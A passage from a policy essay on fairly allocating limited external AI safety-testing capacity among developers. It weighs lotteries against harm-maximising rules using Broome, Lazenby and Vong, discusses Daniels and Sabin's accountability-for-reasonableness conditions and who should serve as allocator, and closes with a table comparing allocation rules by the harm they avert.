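Several developers in a pool may have almost equal claims to the last block. John Broome's theory explains why a lottery is a fair way to choose among them. As Piller reconstructs the argument, withholding an indivisible good from two people with equal claims would be perfectly fair but wasteful. Simply giving it to one of them makes both their chances and their results unequal. A lottery also produces unequal results, but it is fairer because it gives them the same chance. It is justified when the benefit of using the good outweighs the remaining unfairness.

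Broome extends this to unequal claims by giving people chances in proportion to the strength of their claims. Brad Hooker objects with the example of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. Even if the life matters a thousand times more, a proportional lottery would give the second person a small chance of getting the medicine, and Hooker sees nothing unfair in just saving the life. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, because neglecting the much stronger claim would be so unfair that even a small risk of doing so is worse than passing over the weaker claim.

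Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that fair results always come first, so the fairness of a lottery counts only when the possible results are equally fair. Broome thinks the fairness of a lottery can outweigh some unfairness in who finally gets the good. On Lazenby's view, an allocator should use lots to break ties but never to give a weaker claim a chance against a stronger one.

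Lazenby's more limited use of lotteries seems better for outside testing. Developers can mostly claim only impartial treatment, and the people exposed to their models lose if a block goes where it averts less harm. Tossing a coin between a block that would avert 12 units of harm and one that would avert 11 loses half a unit on average, which is less than the likely error in either estimate. Tossing a coin between first blocks at B and E would lose 9.5 units on average. Drawing lots among all five developers for each of the six blocks would avert only 52.5 units on average, about as many as when A and B bought all the testing.

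When estimates are too close to separate, a lottery has an advantage over other tie-breaks. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) prefers lotteries to auctions for settling equal claims because lotteries exclude unjust influences, such as wealth. Saunders adds that a deliberate lottery can also be better than a "natural" one that may be biased. Serving developers in the order they apply would be a natural lottery.

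AI developers also release models while the allocator is still deciding, which can make a simple lottery unfair. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses an example by Gerard Vong. Two sailors fall overboard, and the captain draws lots for the only buoy. Before the captain can throw it to the winner, two more fall in. If the captain now draws lots among the winner and the two newcomers, each newcomer has a one-in-three chance of getting the buoy. Each of the first two sailors had only a one-in-six chance overall, because they had to win both draws.

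Vong would ignore the first draw and hold a new one in which all four have an equal chance. Broome replied that this is unfair to the sailor who had already won. Le Blevennec defends a fix Broome suggested, in which the earlier winner gets a one-in-two chance in the second draw and the two newcomers get one in four each. Across both draws, each of the four then has a one-in-four chance.

If two small companies drew lots for a block of testing capacity and two others released similar models before the test began, an allocator could reopen the draw to include them, using the same weights. It would also need a closing date, because new releases could otherwise keep reopening the draw and prevent testing from ever starting.

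### Who decides

No formula determines how large a pool should be, how much weight to give a poor user, or when two estimates count as a tie, so someone has to decide, and reasonable people will disagree. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) argues that health services facing similar disagreements can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. Norman Daniels and James Sabin had proposed such a process in a 1997 article about health insurers, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*.

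Their process has four conditions, described in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital. Decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. The decisions and the reasons must be public. People must be able to challenge decisions and have them revised. Voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the first three conditions are met.

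Outside testing of AI partly satisfies the condition of relevance. Evaluators who choose assessments by expected risk and by what they would learn have reasons that most people could accept. Leaving a chatbot untested because its developer did not invite evaluators is harder to justify to its users. Good reasons are also not enough if nobody states them. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a study of a programme to cut hospital waiting times in Ontario, found that expert panels mostly relied on similar, justifiable factors but did not spell them out or apply them consistently. The public had no part in the decisions, and the study concluded that the programme only partly met the condition.

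Evaluators have difficulty publishing their reasons for choosing a developer when the model is secret. METR publishes its policy on conflicts of interest, its approach to working with AI companies and a list of its supporters, which include the UK's AI Security Institute. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that when a model is not public, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. METR therefore cannot explain at the time why it chose that developer, though an evaluator could publish its reasons once the model was released.

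Governments vary more in how much they disclose. The revenue and computing thresholds in the state laws are public, but the federal threshold for cyber ability is classified, and CAISI has been unable to publish its assessments since June. The government could keep the threshold secret and still publish how many models it had tested and the general reasons for choosing them.

Existing appeal processes mainly concern what evaluators write. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Nobody divides testing across the whole industry, so neither developers nor their users can appeal the overall division. A central allocator could hear such appeals, but companies would probably file most of them because they can afford lawyers, so the allocator should also let groups that represent users request tests.

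Enforcement is the weakest of the four. The White House accord and the European code leave developers ways to avoid outside testing. The Illinois law carries fines but does not regulate how auditors choose their clients.

Meeting all four conditions would make an allocation more legitimate without making it effective. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 studies that evaluated how health services set priorities. Twelve used Daniels and Sabin's framework, but only five of the 16 considered the consequences of the decisions. An open process can still send testers to the wrong developer, so an allocator should also record how much harm its decisions avert.

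Choosing an allocator involves similar trade-offs. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a two-step process for finding evaluation developers who are both capable and suitable. By that standard, METR has the expertise to allocate testing, but it would be deciding where to send its own staff, and it relies on developers for access. A government office has more authority and can handle classified material, but political leaders can silence it or replace its director.

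A better candidate may be the nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would have less stake in where testers go if it did no testing itself. It would also need the power to assign testers to developers, and funding that no single developer controls.

### The running example under every rule

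The table compares the rules by total harm averted, which favours rules designed to avert the most harm. The figures assume that the allocator's estimates are correct, so the last column lists what each rule requires the allocator to know. In the two screening rows, ten small companies replace E.

| Rule | Blocks for A, B, C, D, E | Harm averted | What the allocator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers buy testing | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 52.5 | Bids |
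| Lottery for every block | Varies | 52.5 on average | Who the developers are |
| Most harm averted | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 73 | Harm that testing would avert at each developer |
| Most harm averted, with the sixth block at random | Varies | 70.6 on average | The same |
| Revenue threshold | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 56 | Revenue, and harm at A and B |
| General capability threshold | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 72 | Capability, and harm at A, B and C |
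| Three blocks required above the capability threshold, A and C first in the queue | 3, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 49 | Capability and order of booking |
| A and B every year, C, D and E in turn | 2, 2, and 2 for one of the others | 60 a year on average | Size |
| One block each, then most harm averted | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 66 | Harm, for the sixth block only |
| Two blocks each for as many developers as possible | 2 each for any three | 30 to 72 | Who the developers are |
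| At most 12 units of harm left at each developer | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 73 | Harm at each developer |
| Double weight for B's poorer users | 1, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 71 | Harm, and how badly off users are |
| Extra weight for developers with few resources | 1, 1, 2, 2, 0 | 66.5 | Harm, and developers' resources |
| Two blocks each for D and E before anyone else | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 48 | Size, and harm for the last two blocks |
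| Three blocks reserved for C, D and E, filled first | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 73 | Size and harm |
| Three blocks reserved for C, D and E, filled last | 1, 1, 3, 1, 0 | 67 | Size and harm |
| Short screens for ten small companies, all harmless | 1, 2, 2, 0, and 1 for screens | 66 | Harm at A to D, and a reliable screen |
| Short screens, one company with 80 units of harm | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 for screens and 2 for that company | 108 | The same |
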